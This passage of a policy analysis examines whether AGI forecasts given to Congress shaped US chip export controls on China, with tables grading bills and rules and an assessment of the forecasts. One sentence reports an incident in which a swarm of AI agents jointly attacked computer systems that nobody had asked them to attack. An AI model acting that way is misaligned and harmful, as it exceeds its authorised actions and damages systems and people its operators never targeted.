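The members at these hearings were not typical of Congress. Four of the fourteen members who asked questions at the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing mentioned AGI or superintelligence. A January 2026 survey found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, or roughly 4% of the 535 voting members. The survey appeared on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that reads out posts from the forum LessWrong.

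The survey used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score each member on three questions: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI could threaten humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, a member who never connected China with AI scored 0, and one whose only reason for their position on AI was China scored 100. The survey compared the scores with ratings of members' ideology from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

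Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The rest did not split clearly by party over AGI. The author names 21 members who take it seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Most of the highest scorers on the threat to humanity were Democrats, though the author thought the overall pattern looked mostly like noise. Most members brought up China when they discussed AI, and the most conservative were more likely to focus exclusively on China.

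The survey supports the impression that few members care much about AGI, but some of its evidence comes from the hearings in the table. Eight of the 21 members it lists took part in those hearings. Raja Krishnamoorthi is listed for announcing his AGI Safety Act, and Jill Tokuda for her question about losing control of AI. The survey also gives a fuller version of Pete Ricketts's remark that the AI race has no clear finish line, in which he adds that it "may be achieving Artificial General Intelligence."

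Other quotations are much less relevant. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, made the list for comparing AI's importance to that of the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said AI raised some of the same questions as nuclear weapons. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made the list for recording a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Torres is missing from the list, despite his remarks to the Select Committee about a race to superintelligence.

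The author checked some of the scores, found them reasonable but noisy, and called the exercise subjective. At least one quotation that Claude collected contained a minor error. A high score is also weak evidence about timing. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects AI to surpass human intelligence "in our lifetime", which could mean decades after a three-year chip control expires.

In a later article for NOTUS, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by whether they were positive, critical or mixed about AI in general. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. This does not contradict the January survey, because members of both parties can take AGI seriously and still disagree about regulation. Mathur's party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents)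 add up to 255, one short of her overall figure.

Mathur emailed every member to check her classification. The January survey included no such check. Ten members gave interviews and 38 sent statements. The replies corrected some mistakes but may have introduced a bias, since offices had a political reason to ask for a milder label. After hearing from them, Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group. She found enough material on 256 members, compared with roughly 380 for Claude, which suggests that Claude either searched more widely or accepted weaker evidence.

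### Who gets invited

The majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets at least one. At the House Oversight hearing, the Democrats invited Nicol Turner Lee, who was skeptical of AGI. The Republican majority invited both Hammond, who leaned toward 2029, and Kinsey Fabrizio, who agreed with Turner Lee that AGI would take longer, so the disagreement did not follow party lines. Fabrizio gave her view when John McGuire asked her and Turner Lee when they expected the singularity.

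Seven of the nine dated claims in the table, all but Bengio's and Hammond's, trace back to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Altman, Clark and Chhabra worked for OpenAI or Anthropic when they testified, and Saunders had worked for OpenAI. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, twice reported what company insiders believed, and Allen quoted the head of Google DeepMind. Members who heard several of these dates might have taken them as independent confirmation, but most reflected one small industry's view of its own progress. People inside the companies see unreleased models and research results, so their view is useful, but they benefit when investors and governments believe that AGI is close.

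Chipmakers have an incentive not to predict AGI soon, because a short timeline strengthens the case for restricting their exports. No chip company executive appears in the table. Lisa Su of AMD testified beside Altman in May 2025, but none of the first ten senators to question the witnesses asked her about his predicted date for AGI.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard from strong critics of chip sales in January 2026. Jon Finer based his case on America's lead in computing power (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026). As evidence that the controls were working, he said that Chinese officials had gradually moved them to the top of their list of grievances, alongside Taiwan. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the same hearing that business executives who "prioritize short-term profit over the national interest", most prominently Jensen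 Huang, seemed to have reshaped American policy. Neither man gave a date for AGI. They and Pottinger came from different political camps but agreed on keeping advanced chips from China, so members could learn little from them about the strongest case for selling.

Two hearings that April show how much the choice of witnesses varies between committees. On April 15, House Energy and Commerce heard from an Intel executive, the head of a technology trade association, and two policy researchers, according to Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that covers hearings. The Select Committee's three witnesses the next day all came from think tanks.

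## Whether the claim decided bills, rules or licenses

Officials and members of Congress did not cite a forecast of AGI when they justified eight chip measures in rule texts, announcements, letters and bill summaries in 2025 and 2026. They instead cited China's military, smuggling, market share and American companies' supply of chips, so all eight measures get the grade "absent". The Remote Access Security Act has no separate grade because BIS put much of the act's purpose into effect by rule in November 2026.

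| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main public argument | Part played by AGI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025 and removed most of the rule in November 2026 | Harm to American exports and alliances | Absent |
| H20 reversals | BIS required licenses in April 2025 and approved sales that August | Market share and leverage over China | Absent |
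| H200 sales | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | American leadership in AI | Absent |
| GAIN AI Act | Passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill | American buyers' access to chips | Absent |
| AI Overwatch Act | House Foreign Affairs approved it 42 to 2; due to join this year's defense bill | Military competition with China | Absent |
| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs approved a version; due to join the defense bill | Smuggling | Absent |
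| MATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs approved a version; due to join the defense bill | China's access to chipmaking equipment | Absent |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not among the three bills due to join the defense bill | Chinese use of restricted chips through the cloud | Not graded |
| November 2026 rule | In force since November 19 | Evasion through data centers in other countries | Absent |

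### The diffusion rule and the H20

The diffusion rule of January 2025 was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to large clusters of chips, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it, "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies," as Morrison Foerster put it. BIS promised a replacement but left the details open. It also gave companies a list of warning signs that a buyer might divert chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

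Sam Altman's forecast of AGI before January 2029 reached the Senate on May 8, after President Trump had confirmed plans to rescind the rule, so it could not have prompted that decision. Altman also did not use the forecast to criticize the rule.

Some of the H20 decisions restricted sales and others allowed them. In the legal analysis *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) writes that the administration had begun to treat chip controls as a flexible tool of trade policy. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, supplied the argument for selling. He thought it was better to preserve American leverage by having Chinese AI run on American chips than to push Chinese buyers toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

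Sacks's argument is stronger if AGI is far away, because this kind of leverage takes years to build and would be worth little if one country gained a lasting advantage first. An official who expected AGI in 2027 would therefore have had a reason to reject the argument. But as Khawam describes it, the argument includes no date for AGI.

Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, objected to the H20 sales in a letter to Howard Lutnick published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025). She complained that the administration had obtained nothing in return on critical minerals, Russia's war in Ukraine or fentanyl. She wrote that DeepSeek had built its model with H20s and that easing the controls would help such companies "out-compete the United States." She asked what the government had sought from China, what it had received, how it would keep the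 chips from the Chinese military, and what its strategy was. She did not ask how soon models trained on those chips might become dangerous.

Jack Clark did connect the H20 to a date in his written answer about the "2026-2027 window", but he sent it to the Select Committee in September, after BIS had approved the sales.

### The H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put President Trump's decision on the H200 into effect in January 2026. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. An official could use the same words to defend a ban, and BIS said little about why selling the chips would preserve that superiority.

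The license conditions show BIS's concerns more clearly. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance before export. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States," a test of relative strength that does not depend on the date.

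Khawam calculates that the 50% limit would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips. That is about twice his figure for Chinese production in 2026, and enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones of early 2026. For someone who accepted Clark's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, this would have been the most important number in the debate. But BIS set the limit as a share of American sales, so the permitted number rises whenever Nvidia sells more chips at home, regardless of how close powerful AI is.

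Seven Democratic senators had challenged the decision in a letter to Lutnick dated December 12, 2025, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Elizabeth Warren signed it with Chuck Schumer, Andy Kim, Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet, Tim Kaine and Elissa Slotkin. They argued that:

- China wanted H200s for AI systems with military and cyber uses.
- The Justice Department had announced a crackdown on smugglers of the same chips only hours before Trump's decision.
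- Sales to China could leave American startups, universities and national laboratories short of chips.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might have won the decision through personal lobbying and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

The senators also reminded Lutnick of his confirmation pledge to stop China from using American tools to compete. They sent him twelve questions, starting with how many chips the administration planned to approve and over what period. They also asked whether he would approve a license for DeepSeek and whether he agreed that developers used H200s for AI that could help make biological weapons. The first question is also relevant to concerns about AGI by 2028, but the senators did not mention AGI.

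Two of the signatories had shown some interest in AGI. Schumer led the group that asked committees in 2024 to define AGI and estimate how likely it was, and the January 2026 survey of Congress listed Slotkin among the members who took AGI seriously. They may have thought that smuggling and corruption would embarrass Lutnick more than a forecast would, or that AGI was not relevant to this sale.

The letter's strongest language about the future came from a federal prosecutor in Texas, whom the senators quoted as saying that "the country that controls AI technology will control the future." The quotation gives a reason to care who leads in AI, but no indication of when the lead will matter most.

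### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI Overwatch Act

The GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025. Khawam writes that congressional negotiators dropped it from the final annual defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the separate bill as "introduced" in August 2026.

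Samuel Hammond had recommended the GAIN AI Act to House Oversight in the same testimony in which he leaned toward 2029 for human-level AI. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the office of the act's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks of Indiana, gives a simpler reason for the act, which is to make chips available to American companies first. It also says the administration adopted the act's core principles in the H200 rule. The rule's conditions on American orders and factory capacity support that, so part of the bill was adopted even though the bill was defeated.

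The AI Overwatch Act goes further. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, introduced it, and his committee approved it on January 21, 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. That version divides advanced chips into two groups:

1. For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department must notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking at least 30 days before it approves a license. Congress can use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale.
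2. For more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells, the department must refuse a license. The same applies to many less powerful chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, so that Nvidia can't design another H20 to fit just under the limit.

The first procedure copies the law on arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto them. Khawam thinks the procedure would still force an administration to defend each controversial sale in public. The mandatory refusals in the second group are much stronger because they don't require Congress to override a veto.

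Supporters described chips as military technology. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls them "the foundation on which advanced militaries are going to be built." Opponents focused on the president's powers. Sacks shared a post that described the bill as an attack on presidential authority and added, "Correct." In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers published very similar criticisms, two of them with the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying them, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

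Mast came closest to a timeline claim a week before the vote, when he said that a lead in AI keeps growing, but he gave no date. If he had said that AGI would arrive by 2028 and that the bill had to cover the years until then, the grade would be "contributing" rather than "decisive", because he also wanted to keep chips from Chinese companies that he linked to the military.

Banks introduced the Senate version in late April 2026. Its sponsors included three Republicans and three Democrats. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Banks says that the winner of an AI arms race "will determine the future of global military superiority." Warren argues there that the chip exports do harm now and will do more later, because Chinese companies will copy the technology and put American ones out of business. Her argument involves time, but it concerns industrial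 competition and gets stronger the longer that competition lasts. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada compares the damage AI could do with the damage done by conventional weapons. Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen refer to America's lead. None of the five senators quoted mentions AGI or superintelligence.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, as Banks introduced it, contains little explanation of why the bill is needed. The license requirement comes right after the title, without the opening list of findings that Congress sometimes uses to justify a law. The full title does refer to "Weaponizable Advanced Technology", which fits the sponsors' emphasis on military use.

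### The defense bill

The Overwatch Act is now one of three chip bills that are not yet law but are due to join the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A July report posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) said that House Foreign Affairs had approved versions of all three "with significant bipartisan support." On December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Two days later, McGuire thought Congress was likely to pass all three bills by the end of the year.

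The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so.

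Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a summary from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the first bill is meant to detect "chip smuggling" and the second to stop China from getting advanced equipment through foreign suppliers. Warren, who supports all three bills, said at Huang's hearing, "Don't send chips to China," and said the same about chipmaking equipment. She also wanted every exported chip to carry a tag showing which country it went to.

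A short timeline was less useful to sponsors of the MATCH Act than to sponsors of the other two bills. Chinese factories can keep running the machines they already own, so a ban on new machines reduces China's chip production gradually. If powerful AI arrives in early 2027, most of that effect will come too late. Location checks could help sooner, but only for chips that companies ship after the requirement takes effect.

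Nvidia lobbied hard against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. At the December hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. He added, "now you're saying you're for it?", so Huang had apparently expressed support for the bill. The Megaspeed scandal probably weakened Nvidia's position, although the three bills were already in the Senate's draft by July.

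### Why the Blackwell ban lasts 18 months

The version of the Overwatch Act in the defense bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Clark told the Select Committee in June 2025 that "truly transformative technology" might also take 18 months, but the match seems to be a coincidence. Banks's office says the bill "affirms" Trump's policy against selling the most advanced chips and extends it for 18 months, but does not explain the number. The senators quoted at the bill's introduction do not connect its restrictions to expected progress in AI either.

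If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 and the period starts then, the 18 months will end around the middle of 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. Altman forecast AGI, and Tarun Chhabra powerful AI, by the end of that term. A sponsor who believed those forecasts would have wanted the ban guaranteed until at least January 2029. Under Clark's forecast, the ban would cover the arrival of powerful AI and more than a year after it. The 18-month length therefore does not clearly follow from any forecast Congress heard.

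The House version instead fixed the technical limits that define the controlled chips for at least 24 months, starting when the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. Mast kept this arrangement in a House defense bill amendment that the House Rules Committee published in June 2026. The period could end months earlier or later depending on when officials finished the strategy, even if nothing changed in AI, so it would be an odd way to cover a predicted date for AGI.

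Khawam suggests a political reason, writing that the 24 months would let Congress see how the new system worked and use up most of Trump's second term. McGuire similarly says the 18-month ban would prevent "future backsliding." The H20 reversals make that concern understandable. The change to 18 months may also have been a compromise. Sacks had attacked the House bill for limiting the president, while Banks presented his version as support for Trump's existing policy.

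If Congress had passed the SAFE Chips Act when senators introduced it in December 2025, its 30-month limits would have expired in June 2028, at almost the same time as the Blackwell ban.

### What moved the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release that the rule that took effect on November 19 was meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries." It added that rapid advances in cloud computing and AI infrastructure had made such access easier. This is a claim about technical progress, but about equipment already in use. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for five more countries.

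A scandal probably affected the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the revelations about Huang. The old rules did not cover sales to Megaspeed, the company at the center of the revelations, because it was Singaporean on paper, so sellers needed no license. McGuire, citing reporting by *The New York Times*, writes that a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS had restricted sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. China's Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy AI chips.

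The idea for the rule predated the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. Mark Beall had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act seventeen months earlier, and BIS has now done by regulation much of what that bill proposed. According to Faisal, the Overwatch Act in the defense bill also covers remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. A later administration could not repeal that provision on its own, as it could a BIS rule.

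The November rule also closed a gap in chip manufacturing. In *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, the House Select Committee on the CCP warns that unclear rules could let TSMC ship advanced chips to designers outside China without proper checks. Huawei had used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of chip dies (the pieces of silicon that become finished chips) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. The committee proposed fixes to BIS, and the rule tightened the checks. The rule is much easier to match to the committee's complaint about this loophole than to any forecast its witnesses gave.

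John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He mentioned "dangerous export control loopholes" and America's lead in the AI race. He did not mention Clark's forecast, although the date it gave, late 2026 or early 2027, was close.

### What public documents can miss

The grades are based on the reasons people chose to publish. Mast needed votes from members with very different views of AI. Nearly all of them could agree that the Chinese military should not have Nvidia's best chips, but a forecast of AGI might have lost him some votes. Sponsors who privately believed such a forecast therefore had good reason to leave it out. Officials who favored sales because they privately thought AGI was decades away also had good reason not to say so.

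Some decisions also produce few documents. BIS issued the H200 rule as final without first inviting public comments, as the law allows, so it did not have to respond to any comments about AGI. BIS officials are the ones who usually testify, but BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule, so that testimony is a weaker guide to the reasons for it. Senators will vote on the three bills as part of a huge defense bill, so their votes will reveal little about what they think of chips.

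Members may have cited a forecast during a committee debate on a bill. One such remark could raise a grade from "absent" to "contributing", but it would not make the forecast decisive if the sponsors had several other reasons for the bill.

Classified briefings leave a larger gap in the public record. Alan Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2023 that he could discuss some export control matters only in a closed hearing, and intelligence officials may have given members classified estimates of Chinese progress. The Overwatch Act could lead to more oversight in private. Under the arms sales system it copies, the State Department consults committees confidentially for weeks before it formally notifies Congress. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings, and senior members can hold up a sale. If Congress treats chips the same way, members could stop an H200 license because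 of a forecast that never appears in any public record.

Searching documents for words can also produce false matches, such as BIS's "super intelligence" label for existing chips. Nextgov reported in October that the State Department had ordered the same wording in all its official communications. A researcher who counted the phrase could mistake this change in vocabulary for a sudden rise in official interest in superintelligence.

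### Evidence of indirect influence

The strongest evidence that ideas about AGI reached legislation is in the defense law for fiscal year 2026. Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials. According to Lawfare, its members must forecast the development of AI, assess adversaries' progress, and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. The final law does not define AGI, but an earlier draft described it as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks."

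Congress would have had little reason to order officials to study AGI unless someone involved thought it might arrive within the period that defense officials plan for. But the provision does not show that a particular witness persuaded lawmakers, and it does not restrict any chips. Negotiators agreed to the study, which cost Nvidia nothing, but removed the GAIN AI Act from the same defense bill. That act would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.

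The Institute for Law & AI warns that Congress sometimes creates such committees more to send a signal than to get something done. This one has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months.

AGI forecasts may also have influenced the bills through AI companies. Khawam notes that some leading AI developers have supported chip restrictions, and that Dario Amodei compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Executives from these companies also gave Congress many of its dates for AGI. They could have made the same forecasts in private meetings with the bills' sponsors, who then used other arguments in public. But these companies also compete with Chinese developers, so their support for a bill does not show that a forecast motivated it.

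The steering committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. If it estimates when AGI will arrive and how far China lags behind, members will have an official forecast to cite in the next debate over chip exports.

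## Whether the forecasts came true and support the controls

Witnesses gave Congress nine dated forecasts between 2023 and 2025, and only Jack Clark's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is close to due. As of December 5, 2026, AI meets only part of Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI". Models can prove famous theorems and finish software tasks that take a person a week, but they still do worse than people at work that requires judgment. Even a correct forecast supports chip controls only if the AI arrives while the controls are keeping China short of chips.

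### The dates so far

| Witness | Forecast | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI possibly within five years | July 2028 |
| William Saunders, 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 |
| Helen Toner, 2024 | AGI in one to twenty years, citing company insiders | 2025 to 2044 |
| Helen Toner, 2025 | AGI in two to five years, citing chief executives | May 2027 to May 2030 |
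| Sam Altman, 2025 | AGI during Trump's term | January 2029 |
| Jack Clark, 2025 | Powerful AI could be buildable | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Samuel Hammond, 2025 | Human-level AI | Around 2029 |
| Tarun Chhabra, 2025 | Powerful AI during Trump's term | January 2029 |
| Gregory Allen, 2025 | All human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, citing Demis Hassabis | About 2030 to 2035 |

Altman and Chhabra took the largest risk of being wrong, because both said the AI would arrive by a fixed date. Bengio and Saunders said only that an early date was possible, so neither would be wrong if 2028 passed without AGI.

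Some shorter-term forecasts are already due. In September 2025, Hammond expected AI agents to handle tasks that take a person a full workday by some point between May and November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models have gone well beyond that and can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

Hammond thought superintelligent AI mathematicians were plausible by the end of 2025, which was too early. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were only "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems, and the major proofs came later that year. Altman's guess that 2026 might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs was right for mathematics.

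### Amodei's definition, part by part

Dario Amodei defined powerful AI in a 2024 essay and repeated the definition in January 2026. A system has to meet all six parts:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. For example, it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
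2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable people.
3. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and ask for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body but can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
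5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work separately or together.

AI has met the mathematical part. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

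AI can write code, but whether it can do a software engineer's whole job is disputed. In January, Amodei said that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI, but he added that an engineer's job includes much more than writing code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement between models, but people were still directing the work.

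*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains such results by saying that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, although he expects superintelligence by 2030.

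AI can now complete tasks that involve days of work, but not yet weeks. Faisal reports that the length of task the leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will go from one week's work to four weeks' in two doublings, by about the summer of 2027. These figures come from METR. Its earlier figure of four hours for Claude Opus 4.5 was for tasks that the model completed half the time, a success rate too low for an employee to keep a job for long.

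METR's newest tests also show that this progress is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can check the answers, which is hard to do for questions such as whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

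Amodei's list does not mention AI research, but such research requires several of the listed abilities at once. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to study how much AI was speeding up AI research there. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

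Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. People also disagree about what the estimate means. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Even crossing it would not mean that AI had replaced human researchers.

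There is less evidence on the other parts of the definition. AI agents can work together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents jointly attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. AI seems to fall short at using ordinary computer programs and robots. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in late November that he expected AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to fold laundry through a robot at roughly human speed, which suggests it can't do so yet. Amodei expected computing clusters big enough to run millions of copies by about 2027, so that part of his forecast may not be due yet.

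Powerful AI has not arrived by Amodei's definition, at least among models the public can use. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", which is a weaker claim than meeting all six parts of his definition. Clark's date will probably be somewhat early, because the trend in long tasks points to mid-2027 and judgment may take longer. But he was much closer than anyone who told Congress that such AI was decades away. It may be impossible to prove him wrong in early 2027, because his wording was cautious and AI companies have stronger models they have not released.

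### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the most important developments in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have alone for research than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is closer to Amodei's definition, so even this group's forecasts do not clearly support Clark's date.

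Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the amount of acceleration it now infers from METR's report. The group checked its new view with several methods. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, while one version of its main model gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

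The group's track record is mixed. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. They now estimate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast published on November 27 (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil does not think there is enough evidence that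 it can. If he is right, Altman and Chhabra will probably miss their deadline.

### When a date supports a control

Chip controls take time to work because Chinese companies already own chips and smugglers find ways around the rules. Clark told the Select Committee that the effects of the controls would "take time to fully materialize", and Mark Beall said at the same hearing that controls always take effect late. Controls will also lose their effect once Chinese factories can make enough good chips. For this reason, Amodei, who strongly supports the controls, thinks they can slow China down by a few years at most.

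Let L be the time until a control takes effect, E the time until China can supply itself with advanced chips, and T the time until the forecast AI arrives, all counted from the day the control is imposed. The forecast supports the control most when L < T < E. Amodei argued that this order holds, because China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and the critical period for powerful AI is very likely to fall within those years.

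Suppose that a new control begins in January 2027, takes one year to work, and lasts until China can supply itself in January 2032. These numbers are only illustrative, with L = 1 and E = 5. There are then three cases:

- Short timeline: the AI arrives in mid-2027 (T = 0.5). Chinese developers still have nearly all the chips they would have had anyway, so the control comes too late.
- Middle timeline: the AI arrives in January 2030 (T = 3). China has been short of chips for two years and will be for two more, so the control works when it matters.
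- Long timeline: the AI arrives in January 2041 (T = 14). Chinese factories have been meeting demand for nine years, so the control has little effect on who builds it first.

Nobody knows T, so we need the probability that it falls between L and E. If F(t) is the probability that the AI has arrived by time t, this equals F(E) − F(L). We can estimate it roughly from the forecasts above. For the AI Futures Project, we use the middle of its range, 50% before 2028, and assume a further 35% from 2028 through 2031. For Erdil, we treat his 20% before 2029 and his median of 2040 as forecasts of the same event, though they differ slightly, and spread the probability evenly between the dates.

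| Forecast | Before the control works (2027) | While it works (2028 to 2031) | After China supplies itself (2032 on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Erdil | 10% | 18% | 72% |

On these numbers, a new control has only a 35% chance of being useful at the critical time even if the AI Futures Project is right, because half of the probability falls before the control takes effect. For a control that is already working, the chance is the sum of the first two columns, which is 85% on the AI Futures Project's forecast and 28% on Erdil's. Belief in short timelines is therefore a much better reason to keep and enforce existing controls than to write new ones that need a year to work.

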